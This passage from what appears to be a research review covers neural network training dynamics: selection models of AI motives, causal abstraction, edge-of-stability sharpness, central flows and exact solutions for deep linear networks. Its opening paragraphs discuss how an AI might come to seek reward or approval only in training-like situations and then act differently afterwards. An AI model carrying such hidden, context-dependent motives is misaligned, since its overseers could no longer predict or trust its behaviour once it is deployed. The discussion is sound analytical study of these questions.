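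*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original account, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, depending on what motivated it. In the Price equation, two patterns that lead to the same actions throughout training have the same fitness, so selection leaves the ratio of their shares unchanged however long training lasts. Which of them will control the AI in a new situation therefore depends on how common each was initially and on how the learning rule changes them, not on selection.

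Some versions include more detail about the learning rule. *Physics of RL*, which formalises parts of the model, considers training in many different environments. A pattern useful in all of them, such as reward-seeking, may grow faster than one useful in only a few, provided that what the network learns in one environment transfers to the others. An AI may also improve faster with some motives than with others. For example, an AI that reasons explicitly about its reward might discover effective strategies sooner, even if it does badly at first. Experiments could disprove either claim.

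Other researchers choose larger units. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a language model learns to produce realistic human characters when it learns to predict human writing. Later training then selects and refines one relatively stable persona, as summarised in *From personas to intentions*. The Price equation would hold whether we described the same training as selection among cognitive patterns or among personas. The descriptions differ only if they lead to different predictions about new behaviour. For instance, if personas are the real units, rewarding one trait should also strengthen unrewarded traits that tend to accompany it in human writing.

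Critics complain that selection arguments often reach large conclusions without considering how training works. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever people approve of its answers. Those rewards are equally consistent with an AI that always seeks approval, one that seeks it only until next year, and one that seeks it only in conversations like those in training, so they do not establish that the AI will come to seek approval in general. Most people would dismiss the last two possibilities as needlessly complicated. They may be right, but that is a claim about which solutions gradient descent finds easily, and it does not follow from the idea of selection.

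Training also reinforces only behaviour that occurs. A game may contain a bug that gives an enormous score after a long, exact sequence of moves. If the AI never tries that sequence, no update will reinforce it, and the AI will finish training without having maximised its score.

Selection arguments can still work without a full account of the mechanism. Animal breeders made useful predictions long before anyone knew about DNA, because they could measure how much a trait varied and how well offspring inherited it. The corresponding evidence for an AI would be a measured difference in some motive between networks, and evidence that training acts on that difference. Reinforcement learning often produces agents that continue to score well in situations similar to their training, so some generalisation of the rewarded behaviour is likely. But this does not show what an agent will do when two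 motives that led to the same actions in training would lead to different ones.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

The other flexible description concerns what a trained network computes. Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and has to report whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are the same, stores the answers as B₁ and B₂, and then checks whether B₁ equals B₂. The network might do this, or it might reach the right output another way.

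To test such a hypothesis, researchers run the network on one input and record the activations that are supposed to hold B₁. Then they run it on a second input, but replace the same activations with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should match the algorithm's output when B₁ comes from the first input and everything else from the second. The proportion of swaps that produce the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy. If every swap does, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

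Networks rarely store a variable like B₁ in a few dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They exchange some of these coordinates and convert the result back. Usually the map is linear and only rotates the axes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

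They proved that, under five assumptions, some map will then produce a perfect score for any algorithm that solves the task:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input, so two different inputs never lead to the same activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one set of activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
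- The network itself solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost always satisfies the second. The third may fail in theory, but existing language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

The map is like an enormous lookup table. Because the activations identify the input, the map can look up the value B₁ should have and write it in a chosen place. After the swap, the map has to convert the new combination back into activations. The third assumption guarantees that some activations lead to the output the algorithm requires, so the map can return those. This works even if the network never calculated B₁. Sutter and colleagues compare their construction to an extreme form of overfitting because it requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs.

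A proof that such a map exists does not mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones. They first studied a small three-layer network that had learned the task with four objects almost perfectly. Linear maps fitted the algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which would suggest that the variables are easy to find only in certain layers. With non-linear maps, however, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer.

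They also tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map scored over 80% on a small untrained network. The theorem does not cover this case, because an untrained network does not solve the task. The algorithm's success must have come largely from the map, which had learned from thousands of swaps what the output should be.

The results were more striking for the Pythia language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other name. Models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn this task, while those with 160 million and 410 million do. Yet non-linear maps gave perfect scores on untrained models of every size. For the two smallest models, the scores were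 lower after training than before.

### Replies to the theorem

One response is to allow only linear maps, and the Pythia experiments give this some support. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including the first, so its score contained no information about training. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability and approached 100% only at the end.

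Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so it may have learned part of the solution itself. Some networks also store information in ways that linear maps miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. These networks represent each symbol by a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the sequence by the order of magnitude of the vector's length. A rule that permits only linear maps would reject a correct account of these networks.

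Another response is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. In the Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training, so the complexity needed for a good fit fell as the model learned. That trend is informative even if no single score is. But researchers have not agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. They had the same argument a few years earlier about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never resolved it.

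Researchers can also test a map on data it was not trained on. In most of the experiments, the test sentences were new but used names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, the map failed on the test sentences, as one would expect if it had memorised associations between names and outputs. A map that had identified a variable in the model should work for any name the model can handle.

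Geiger and colleagues place the theorem in an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, if any mapping between physical states and computational states will do, even very simple objects carry out almost any computation. David Chalmers answered that the parts of the object must also have the right causal relations to each other. The theorem is a stronger version of the original argument because it meets causal conditions of this kind, in that every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts.

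A tiny circuit for the task with four objects illustrates the problem. It calculates D₁, whether the first pair is the same, and separately calculates D₂, the final answer, directly from all four objects. It never calculates B₂, whether the second pair is the same. But B₂ is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so a reversible change of variables can replace D₂ with B₂. The circuit then looks as if it used the obvious algorithm. However, changing B₁, that algorithm's variable for the first pair, while leaving B₂ alone requires replacing the rules for both D₁ and D₂, because overwriting D₁ has no effect on the answer.

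Geiger and colleagues allow such maps. They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives complete control over the circuit's behaviour, but they deny that every true statement of this kind is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs and how it will change with further training, not just how it handles one fixed set of inputs. A child who solves the puzzle by comparing the two relations should still solve it when arrows replace the faces. An artificial map gives no reason to expect a network to generalise in this way, whereas variables that are natural to the network may.

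Sutter and colleagues tried three algorithms on the small network, and training produced nearly perfect artificial maps for two of them. For the third, which copies the first object before calculating the answer, the score stayed at about 50%, and further experiments suggested that the map was too small. Researchers therefore cannot rely on artificial maps being hard to find, although Geiger and colleagues describe them as very hard to learn in practice, even with reversible networks of several layers.

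### From a network to its training

The theorem concerns the computation of one network with fixed weights, so it does not imply that every account of how a network changes is equally acceptable. A description of training has to follow the same variables throughout. Someone could apply the theorem separately to every checkpoint at which the network solves the task and find a perfect map each time, but the maps could be completely different, and then no variable would persist from one checkpoint to the next.

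A cruder version of Putnam's argument does apply to training. As long as no two checkpoints are identical, one can write a table that pairs each checkpoint, in order, with a stage of an invented history. The table might describe a network that learned nouns, then verbs, then irony, and it would fit the run perfectly. But it would be useless for the next run, or for the same run with different data. A description of training has content to the extent that it still holds after such changes, which can be tested in several ways.

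### Five tests for a level of description

At a good level of description, early measurements should predict the outcome of new runs. If circuits are a good level, for example, their strengths at step 1,000 under a new seed should indicate which one will contribute most to the network's output at step 50,000. Researchers have to choose the circuits and how to measure them before seeing how the run ends, because explaining a finished run is much easier than predicting it.

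Intervening on the units should change later training in the predicted way. For example, blocking movement along the direction linked to carrying digits in addition should stop a network from learning to carry while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Removing a part from the finished network is a weaker test because it shows what the network depends on now, which may differ from what it depended on while learning.

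Each unit's future should depend mainly on its own present state. If x_i(t) is the strength of unit i at step t, x_i(t+1) should be close to a function of x_i(t) and perhaps one or two shared quantities, such as the remaining error. A single layer can fail this test badly. In the image classifier that Lan and colleagues studied, whether the last layer helped or hurt depended on how late it responded compared with the other layers. When every unit depends on the details of all the others, following one unit explains little, and it would be better to look for combinations of units that are more independent.

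The description should hold across seeds and network sizes. In the molecule-writing models, "Head 3 learns to match brackets" does not hold across seeds. "Some head learns to match brackets" would, but it would not hold for the smaller model, where several heads matched brackets together. A more general description is often more robust, but it predicts less about any particular run.

Finally, the description should do better than a simpler one. Kangaslahti and colleagues used directions of high curvature to find digit carrying in addition problems, but random directions gave a cluster almost as pure. The right comparison depends on the claim. For a claim about an algorithm, it may be the score on an untrained network, and for one about a feature, a count of how often something occurs in the training data. A more detailed description can still be worth the extra work if it also predicts the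 effect of an intervention that the simpler one cannot describe.

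## Why curvature settles near a value set by the learning rate

The most successful predictions about training in parameter space concern curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters change. When researchers train a network on its whole dataset at every step, the greatest curvature usually rises to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays close to that value. The rule gives a number in advance and holds across many architectures, so it does well on several of the five tests above.

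### The stability limit

With one parameter, the curvature is the second derivative of the loss. With many parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of parameters. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, S.

Suppose the loss is L(x) = ½Sx², which is lowest at x = 0. The slope at x is Sx, so a gradient step gives

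x(t+1) = x(t) − ηSx(t) = (1 − ηS)x(t)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate and S is the curvature. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so S must be less than 2/η. At η = 0.1, the limit is 20.

| Curvature | Factor per step | Error after 10 steps, starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.00001 |
| 20 | −1 | 0.01 |
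| 25 | −1.5 | 0.58 |

At a curvature of 15, each step overshoots the lowest point but lands closer to it than before, while at 25 each step overshoots and lands further away. A quadratic loss with many parameters behaves like this along each eigenvector separately, so a single direction with a curvature above 20 is enough to make training diverge.

### Sharpness rises and then levels off

The loss of a real network is not quadratic, so its curvature changes as the parameters move. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during this kind of training, called full-batch gradient descent. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose for almost the whole run without reaching the limit of 600.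 They called this rise progressive sharpening.

With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the direction of highest curvature, a little further each time, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. The swings would have kept growing on a quadratic loss, but here the loss came down again and continued to fall over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at 200 or just above. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

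They also cut the learning rate partway through one run, from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, after the sharpness had settled at 200. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped at the new limit of 300, so the learning rate, not the data or the architecture, had been holding it at 200. Under gradient descent with momentum, the sharpness also levelled off, but at a different limit. For the most common form of momentum, this limit is (2 + 2m)/η, where η is the learning rate and m is the proportion of the previous step that carries over. With η = 0.1 and m = 0.9, the limit is 38.

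A small enough learning rate avoids the edge but makes training slow. When VGG, a standard image network, was trained with almost infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the limit throughout training would have required a learning rate under 0.0009.

With the small batches that most people use, sharpness tends to stay lower and does not settle at one predictable value. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) argues that full-batch sharpness can be misleading in this setting, and instead uses "batch sharpness", which measures curvature along the directions of the noisy updates.

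### How the swings lower the curvature

In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explained why training does not diverge at the edge. The loss is like a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Parameters at a distance x from the valley floor along the steepest direction have an extra loss of ½Sx², where S is the sharpness. This extra loss is smaller where the valley is less sharp, so the gradient contains a term ½x²∇S, which points in the direction that increases sharpness fastest. A gradient step goes against this term and lowers the sharpness. The effect is negligible when x is tiny but grows as x². A quadratic approximation misses it because it treats S as constant.

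Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Near the limit, the two variables follow approximately

x(t+1) = −(1 + ηy(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η(α − ½βx(t)²)

Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. While the swings are small, the sharpness climbs by about ηα per step. Once it passes the limit, y is positive and the swings grow. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and once it drops below the limit, the swings shrink again. With α = 2 and β = 100, for example, the sharpness starts to fall when the size of x exceeds 0.2. After a change of variables, these are the predator-prey equations from ecology.

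Gradient descent therefore behaves as if it were minimising the loss under the constraint that S stays at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved this under certain conditions, including that only one direction is unstable and that α is positive, meaning that progressive sharpening occurs. They assume progressive sharpening, so their account explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η but not why it rises.

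### A smooth path through the oscillations

When several directions reach the limit together, their swings interact and are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided following them in detail by asking where the parameters are on average. Over a few steps, the swings to either side cancel, so the average of x is zero. The average of x² is not, and the extra term in the gradient depends on x². The averaged parameters therefore follow a smooth path, the central flow:

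dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. It can be calculated without measurement, because the sharpness stays constant at the edge, which requires σ² = 2α/β. This is the balance point of the cycle that Damian and colleagues described. With this value, the central flow follows the gradient minus the part that would raise the sharpness. A similar condition determines the swings when several directions are unstable.

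Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer learned to classify part of CIFAR-10, while an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model learned to sort sequences. They also computed the gradient flow, the path that infinitely small steps would take. In the vision transformer, with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. From then on, the gradient flow moved far from the network's actual parameters, but the central flow stayed close to them. The central flow also predicted the average size of the swings along each of three unstable directions, although the individual swings looked erratic. Across the six architectures, it generally matched the smoothed loss curve and the network's outputs.

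The central flow matches training less closely at larger learning rates and in networks with abrupt components such as ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The match is also usually worse for the −log p loss than for squared error. The derivation is informal and does not cover small batches or momentum. Computing the flow requires the full dataset and the derivatives of the sharpness, which is feasible only for small networks. The central flow therefore shows which aspects of the process matter for the long-term path, but using it to forecast a run takes a lot of computation.

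The central flow makes the jagged loss curve easier to understand. The loss along this flow always falls. The measured loss is higher because the swings keep the parameters up on the valley walls, and it fluctuates as the swings grow and shrink. In this picture, a higher learning rate moves the parameters faster but confines them to a flatter region.

### Removing the steepest directions

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that the gradient soon lies almost entirely within a few directions of greatest curvature, about as many as there are classes in the data. It suggested that learning may happen along these directions.

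Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this on a small fully connected network for digits, a convolutional network for photographs and a transformer for sentences. They trained each with small batches until the steepest directions held about 95% of the gradient's length. First-order shares depend on squared length, so these directions would receive about 90% of the credit for the fall in loss at each step. They then continued training either with only the part of each update that lay along the steepest directions, which they recalculated at every step, or with that part removed.

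When updates were confined to the steepest directions, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slightly. Updates without those directions worked as well as the originals. The convolutional network had reached only about 53% accuracy on its training data when the updates were changed, so the effect was not limited to the last stages of training.

A two-parameter example from the same work shows why the gradient's direction can be a poor guide to where training makes lasting progress. Let the loss be ½(1000x² + y²), a valley with steep walls in the x direction and a gentle descent along y. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5 the slopes are 10 and 0.5, so the gradient points almost entirely across the valley. Yet x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. A step towards the valley floor removes some of that 0.05, but randomness in the next batches soon restores it, so only movement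 along y makes lasting progress. Consistent with this explanation, the gradient stopped pointing along the most sharply curved directions as soon as Song and colleagues switched from small batches to the full dataset.

At the edge of stability, the gradient points along the steepest directions even without random batches, because the parameters swing back and forth along those directions. Song and colleagues trained the digit network on its full dataset with η = 0.1, and the sharpness settled near 2/η = 20. Removing the steepest directions from the updates again did no harm to progress. This follows from the quadratic formula. If the slope along a direction is g and the curvature is 2/η, a step lowers the loss by ηg² to first order, but the curvature adds ½ × (2/η) × (ηg)² = ηg² back, so the parameters land at the same height on the opposite wall of the valley.

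*BSFA* (2025) also found that enlarging or shrinking the steep part of each update hardly changed the speed of training, whereas rescaling the rest changed it a lot. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the result to training in which several machines update their own copies of a network and periodically average them.

The steep directions still matter for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that training without them from the start often diverges at larger learning rates. Song and colleagues also found that sharpness rose faster when they removed these directions, which is consistent with the swings holding it down. Movement along the steep directions limits where the parameters can go, but it doesn't produce the lasting fall in the loss.

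This is a reason for caution about methods such as POLCA, which looks for abilities along directions of high curvature. A direction's large share of the gradient is not enough to show that the network learns along it. This doesn't refute such methods, because moving along a direction can help some examples and harm others while leaving the average loss unchanged.

### Rescaling the weights

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a different objection to sharpness. If someone multiplies all the weights leading into a ReLU unit by 10 and divides the weights leading out by 10, the network computes the same function, but its sharpness can change greatly.

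For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by both, with loss ½(ab − 1)². Any pair with ab = 1 has zero loss and sharpness a² + b². The sharpness is 2 when a = b = 1 but 100.01 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, although both networks give the same output for every input.

Dinh and colleagues criticised the popular idea that networks generalise well because training finds flat regions of the loss. Their argument is a serious problem for that idea, since two networks that compute the same function must generalise equally well. The idea also has weak experimental support. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found that sharpness predicted generalisation poorly and was more closely related to settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data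 unlike their training set.

The objection does not affect the edge of stability, which concerns how the parameters move. At η = 0.1, gradient descent is stable near a = b = 1, but near a = 10 and b = 0.1 the sharpness is five times the limit, so small errors grow. Rescaling changes how gradient descent behaves, so a quantity that predicts this behaviour has to change too. For the same reason, the relevant curvature depends on the learning rule. For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, Cohen and colleagues had to rescale the Hessian by each parameter's step size to find the quantity that settles at a limit.

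### From curvature to data

Sharpness is a single number that depends on all the weights, and the direction of the swings also combines many of them. Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability among the simple laws that support their case for aggregate quantities, and it gives no comparable support to explanations based on single weights. Sharpness is also a poor guide to what a network has learned, since an image classifier and a sorting model can both settle at a sharpness of 200. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their central flows describe only the loss landscape. The flows don't show how the limit on sharpness affects learning, or which layers raise and lower it.

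Some researchers have looked to the data to explain why sharpness rises. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, analysed a very simple network with one unit per layer and defined the difficulty of a dataset as

Q = Σ_i d_i²/σ_i²

Here σ_i is the strength of pattern i in the inputs, and d_i is how much the correct answers depend on it. A pattern with d = 1 adds 0.01 to Q if its strength is 10, but 100 if its strength is 0.1. The network needs large weights to use a weak pattern, and large weights make the loss curve more sharply. Q increases with the size of the dataset. It also helped predict how much the sharpness rose in ordinary fully connected networks. A property of the data, calculated before training, can therefore partly explain sharpness, which is a quantity in parameter space.

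Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, connected the swings to particular features. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images whose loss changed most in a single step. Many belonged to pairs of small groups that shared a prominent feature but needed opposite responses to it, such as planes and other things against a blue sky. One step made the network more likely to answer "plane" whenever it detected sky, and the next made it less likely, so the losses on the two groups rose and fell in alternation. The same swing can therefore be described as movement along a steep direction, a change in how the network uses a feature, or a conflict between two sets of examples. The last two descriptions identify the feature and examples involved, which the sharpness does not. However, Rosenfeld and Risteski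 sorted the images into groups by eye, gave no formal definition of a feature, and only conjectured that such conflicts cause the edge of stability.

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested whether the edge changes which examples a network learns. They trained networks to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 photographs and tracked four groups of 50: typical images, ambiguous images, typical images with the wrong label, and artificial outliers made by shifting typical images away from the average of the other class. When the sharpness reached the limit, they split each run into two copies. They left one unchanged and halved the learning rate of the other, which moved it away from the edge for a time.

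After an equal amount of training, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps, the copy at the edge had made more progress on the outliers and the mislabelled images, while the other copy had made more progress on the typical and ambiguous ones. The outliers' gradients pointed almost exactly along the steepest direction when the run reached the edge. When the researchers instead shifted each outlier by the same distance in its own random direction, this alignment collapsed and the advantage largely disappeared. The advantage therefore depended largely on the outliers being unusual in the same way.

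This does not necessarily contradict Song and colleagues' finding that movement along the steepest directions fails to reduce the average loss, because that average can hide changes in groups as small as 50 images out of 10,000. Also, in the theory that Kwag and colleagues use, the gain comes from the push towards lower sharpness rather than from the swings. Alignment with the steepest direction is only a convenient proxy for how much that push helps a group.

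Their results on unaltered photographs are more modest. Before training reached the edge, an image's distance from its class average was almost unrelated to how closely its gradient followed the steepest direction (a rank correlation of −0.11). At the edge, the correlation was 0.39. The trade-off between groups also weakened as the number of classes grew. In convolutional networks, distance in pixels is a less reliable guide to which group benefits, because the features the network learns change which images have similar gradients. To predict the effect of the edge in these networks, researchers would have to measure those features as well as the curvature.

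## Linear networks that can be solved exactly

For most networks, researchers have to propose features or directions that might matter and then test them. A deep linear network is simple enough that they can derive the right variables from the update rule. It has several layers of weights with no nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, between them, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs and a single layer could compute the same function. Training is still complicated because the layers multiply one another, so the gradient for a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the next.

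### From weights to modes

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the case with two layers of weights. The network's output is W₂W₁x, where x is the list of inputs, W₁ connects the inputs to a layer of hidden units, and W₂ connects the hidden units to the outputs. The loss is the squared error. If the steps are small, the weights follow

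dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

C is the matrix of correlations between the inputs and the correct outputs, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and time is measured in units set by the learning rate. These equations assume whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated with each other and vary equally. C is then the only property of the data that affects training.

Singular value decomposition splits C into a sum of terms s u vᵀ. In each term, v is a pattern of inputs, u is a pattern of outputs, and the singular value s measures how strongly v predicts u. The input patterns are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output patterns. Suppose a network has to learn y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂. Adding these equations gives y₁ + y₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂), and subtracting them gives y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The singular values are therefore 3, for the sum of the inputs, and 1, for their difference.

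Now suppose that each input pattern initially feeds its own direction among the hidden units, and that this direction feeds only the matching output pattern. The patterns then never mix. If p is the strength of the connection into the hidden layer and q the strength of the connection out of it,

dp/dt = q(s − pq)

dq/dt = p(s − pq)

The strength of the whole route from input pattern to output pattern is a = pq. By the product rule, da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). If the two layers are balanced, meaning that p = q, then p² + q² = 2a and

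da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Each route is a mode, a pattern of joint change in many weights that one variable can describe. A mode grows slowly at first because a is small, then quickly, and stops when a reaches s. Starting from a₀, it reaches half its final strength at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). With a₀ = 0.001, this time is about 1.33 for the sum and 3.45 for the difference.

| Time | Strength of the sum (s = 3) | Strength of the difference (s = 1) | Loss |
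|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

At time 2 the network has learned the sum but not the difference, so it responds almost identically to the two inputs. The influence of x₂ on y₁ rises to about 1.45 and then falls back to its correct value of 1. Anyone following that influence alone would see the network learn something and then partly unlearn it, although both modes only grow.

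Real training starts from random weights, so several modes overlap in the hidden layer and interfere with each other, but the full equations contain terms that push them apart. Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations that started from small random weights, using 32 inputs with 1,000 properties each. The predicted curves were a reasonable approximation, though interference delayed learning. The curves also roughly matched learning in a nonlinear network on the same task, but Saxe and colleagues warned that the match probably depends on the task.

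### Where the levels coincide

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied the same equations to learning about living things. A small example dataset has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying. The singular values are about 2.65 for what all four share, 1.73 for the contrast between animals and plants, and 1 each for canary against salmon and oak against rose. If every mode starts at a strength of 0.001, the shared mode reaches half-strength at time 1.49, the animal-plant mode at 2.15, and the remaining two at 3.45, all approximately.

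The network therefore learns the broad distinction before the fine ones. When it has learned the first but not yet the others, it gives the canary and the salmon almost the same score for flying. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to the false beliefs that children hold between stages of development.

The contrast between animals and plants is a combination of weights, √a r vᵀ in the first layer and √a u rᵀ in the second, where r is the mode's direction among the hidden units. It is also a feature, because the hidden activity along r is positive for animals and negative for plants, with a size proportional to √a. It is also a data statistic, because s u vᵀ is one of the terms in the correlation matrix. The same number a describes its growth at every level, so researchers do not have to choose here between explaining training by weights, features or data.

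Single neurons are still a poor unit of description, because the direction r depends on the random seed. The contrast may involve different hidden units in every run, but when the network learns it depends only on s and the starting strength.

The timing depends on the network's depth as well as the data. In a network with one layer of weights, each mode follows da/dt = s − a, so every mode reaches half-strength at about t = 0.69, whatever its singular value. The network ends up with the same function as a deeper one trained on the same data, but it doesn't learn the strong patterns first. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) likewise finds that depth changes how a linear network's accuracy develops but not which functions the network can compute.

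### Lazy and rich training

The mode equation applies only when the initial weights are small and balanced. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, show why with a network that has only two weights, p and q, and a target output of 2. The output is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 2 and 0.5, but it initially rises at a rate of 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second. Predicting how the output will change therefore requires knowing p² + q² as well as the output. This sum also gave the sharpness in the earlier example of rescaled weights.

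Gradient descent with very small steps never changes p² − q². If c is its value, then

da/dt = √(c² + 4a²) (s − a)

When c is zero, this is the original mode equation. When c is much larger than a, the square root is nearly constant, and every mode approaches its final strength at nearly the same rate. With c = 10 and a starting strength of 0.001, the modes with s = 3 and s = 1 both reach half-strength at time 0.07, approximately. The early plateau disappears, and the network no longer learns the modes one after another.

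Suppose the weight into the hidden layer is the larger one. For s = 3, it grows only from 3.16 to 3.29, while the weight out of the hidden layer grows from almost zero to 0.91. The hidden unit's response to the input hardly changes, and the network learns mainly by changing the weight applied to that response. Researchers call this regime lazy, and call training rich when the hidden features change substantially.

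In lazy training, as in the extremely wide networks mentioned earlier, the data and the initial similarities in Domingos's formula are enough to predict the outputs. Describing how features form would add little, because few form. In rich training, predicting the outputs also requires tracking how those similarities change.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, found exact solutions for the whole range between lazy and rich training. They follow the network's function W₂W₁ together with the matrices W₁ᵀW₁ and W₂W₂ᵀ, which describe how similarly the hidden layer represents different inputs and outputs. Their solutions still require whitened inputs and an imbalance between the layers that is the same in every hidden direction. One common way of choosing random weights comes close to meeting the second requirement in very wide networks. Training can be lazy even when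 both layers' initial weights are small, if one layer's are much smaller than the other's.

Nonlinear networks show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate one with three. With the larger network's output multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions the smaller network used. With the output multiplied by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. The smaller multiplier forces the weights to change more to produce the same output.

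The best level of description can therefore depend on a setting as simple as an output multiplier. It may also differ between stages of training the same model. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is nearly lazy.

### Correlated inputs

Without whitening, the updates also depend on the correlations between inputs. The modes stay separate if the input patterns v are eigenvectors of the input correlation matrix. A mode whose input pattern has variance κ then grows to s/κ instead of s.

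Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, point out that any finite sample of data breaks this condition at least slightly. They studied how the final network changes with the strength of weight decay. Only the strengths of the modes change when the condition holds, but when it fails, the patterns also rotate, and a list of strengths no longer describes the network. Two correlation matrices still contain everything about the data that can affect a linear network's training, so a description of the data remains sufficient even without independent modes.

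Ladewig and colleagues call the complete set of weights a microstate. They call the product of the layers' weight matrices, which determines the output for every input, a macrostate. Many microstates correspond to each macrostate. For example, in a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, the best solutions form a closed loop in parameter space.

The growth of a mode depends on p² + q², so the macrostate is normally not enough to predict training. Weight decay can make it enough by reducing the imbalance between layers. Under a penalty of strength β, this imbalance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2βt), so training gradually creates the balance that the simple theory assumes. Once the layers are balanced, the macrostate's next change depends only on its current value and the data.

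Weight decay also removes weak modes. With whitened inputs, one hidden layer and weight decay of strength β, a mode with singular value s ends with strength s − β, or zero if β is larger than s. If β is 0.4, modes with singular values of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3 end with strengths of 0.55, 0.15 and 0. Ladewig and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits. Under strong weight decay, all layers used about the same number of independent directions, and this number jumped at certain values of β. When β was below about 0.02, the layers differed and the sudden changes in the singular values disappeared, so the linear description failed.

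### Pathways that race

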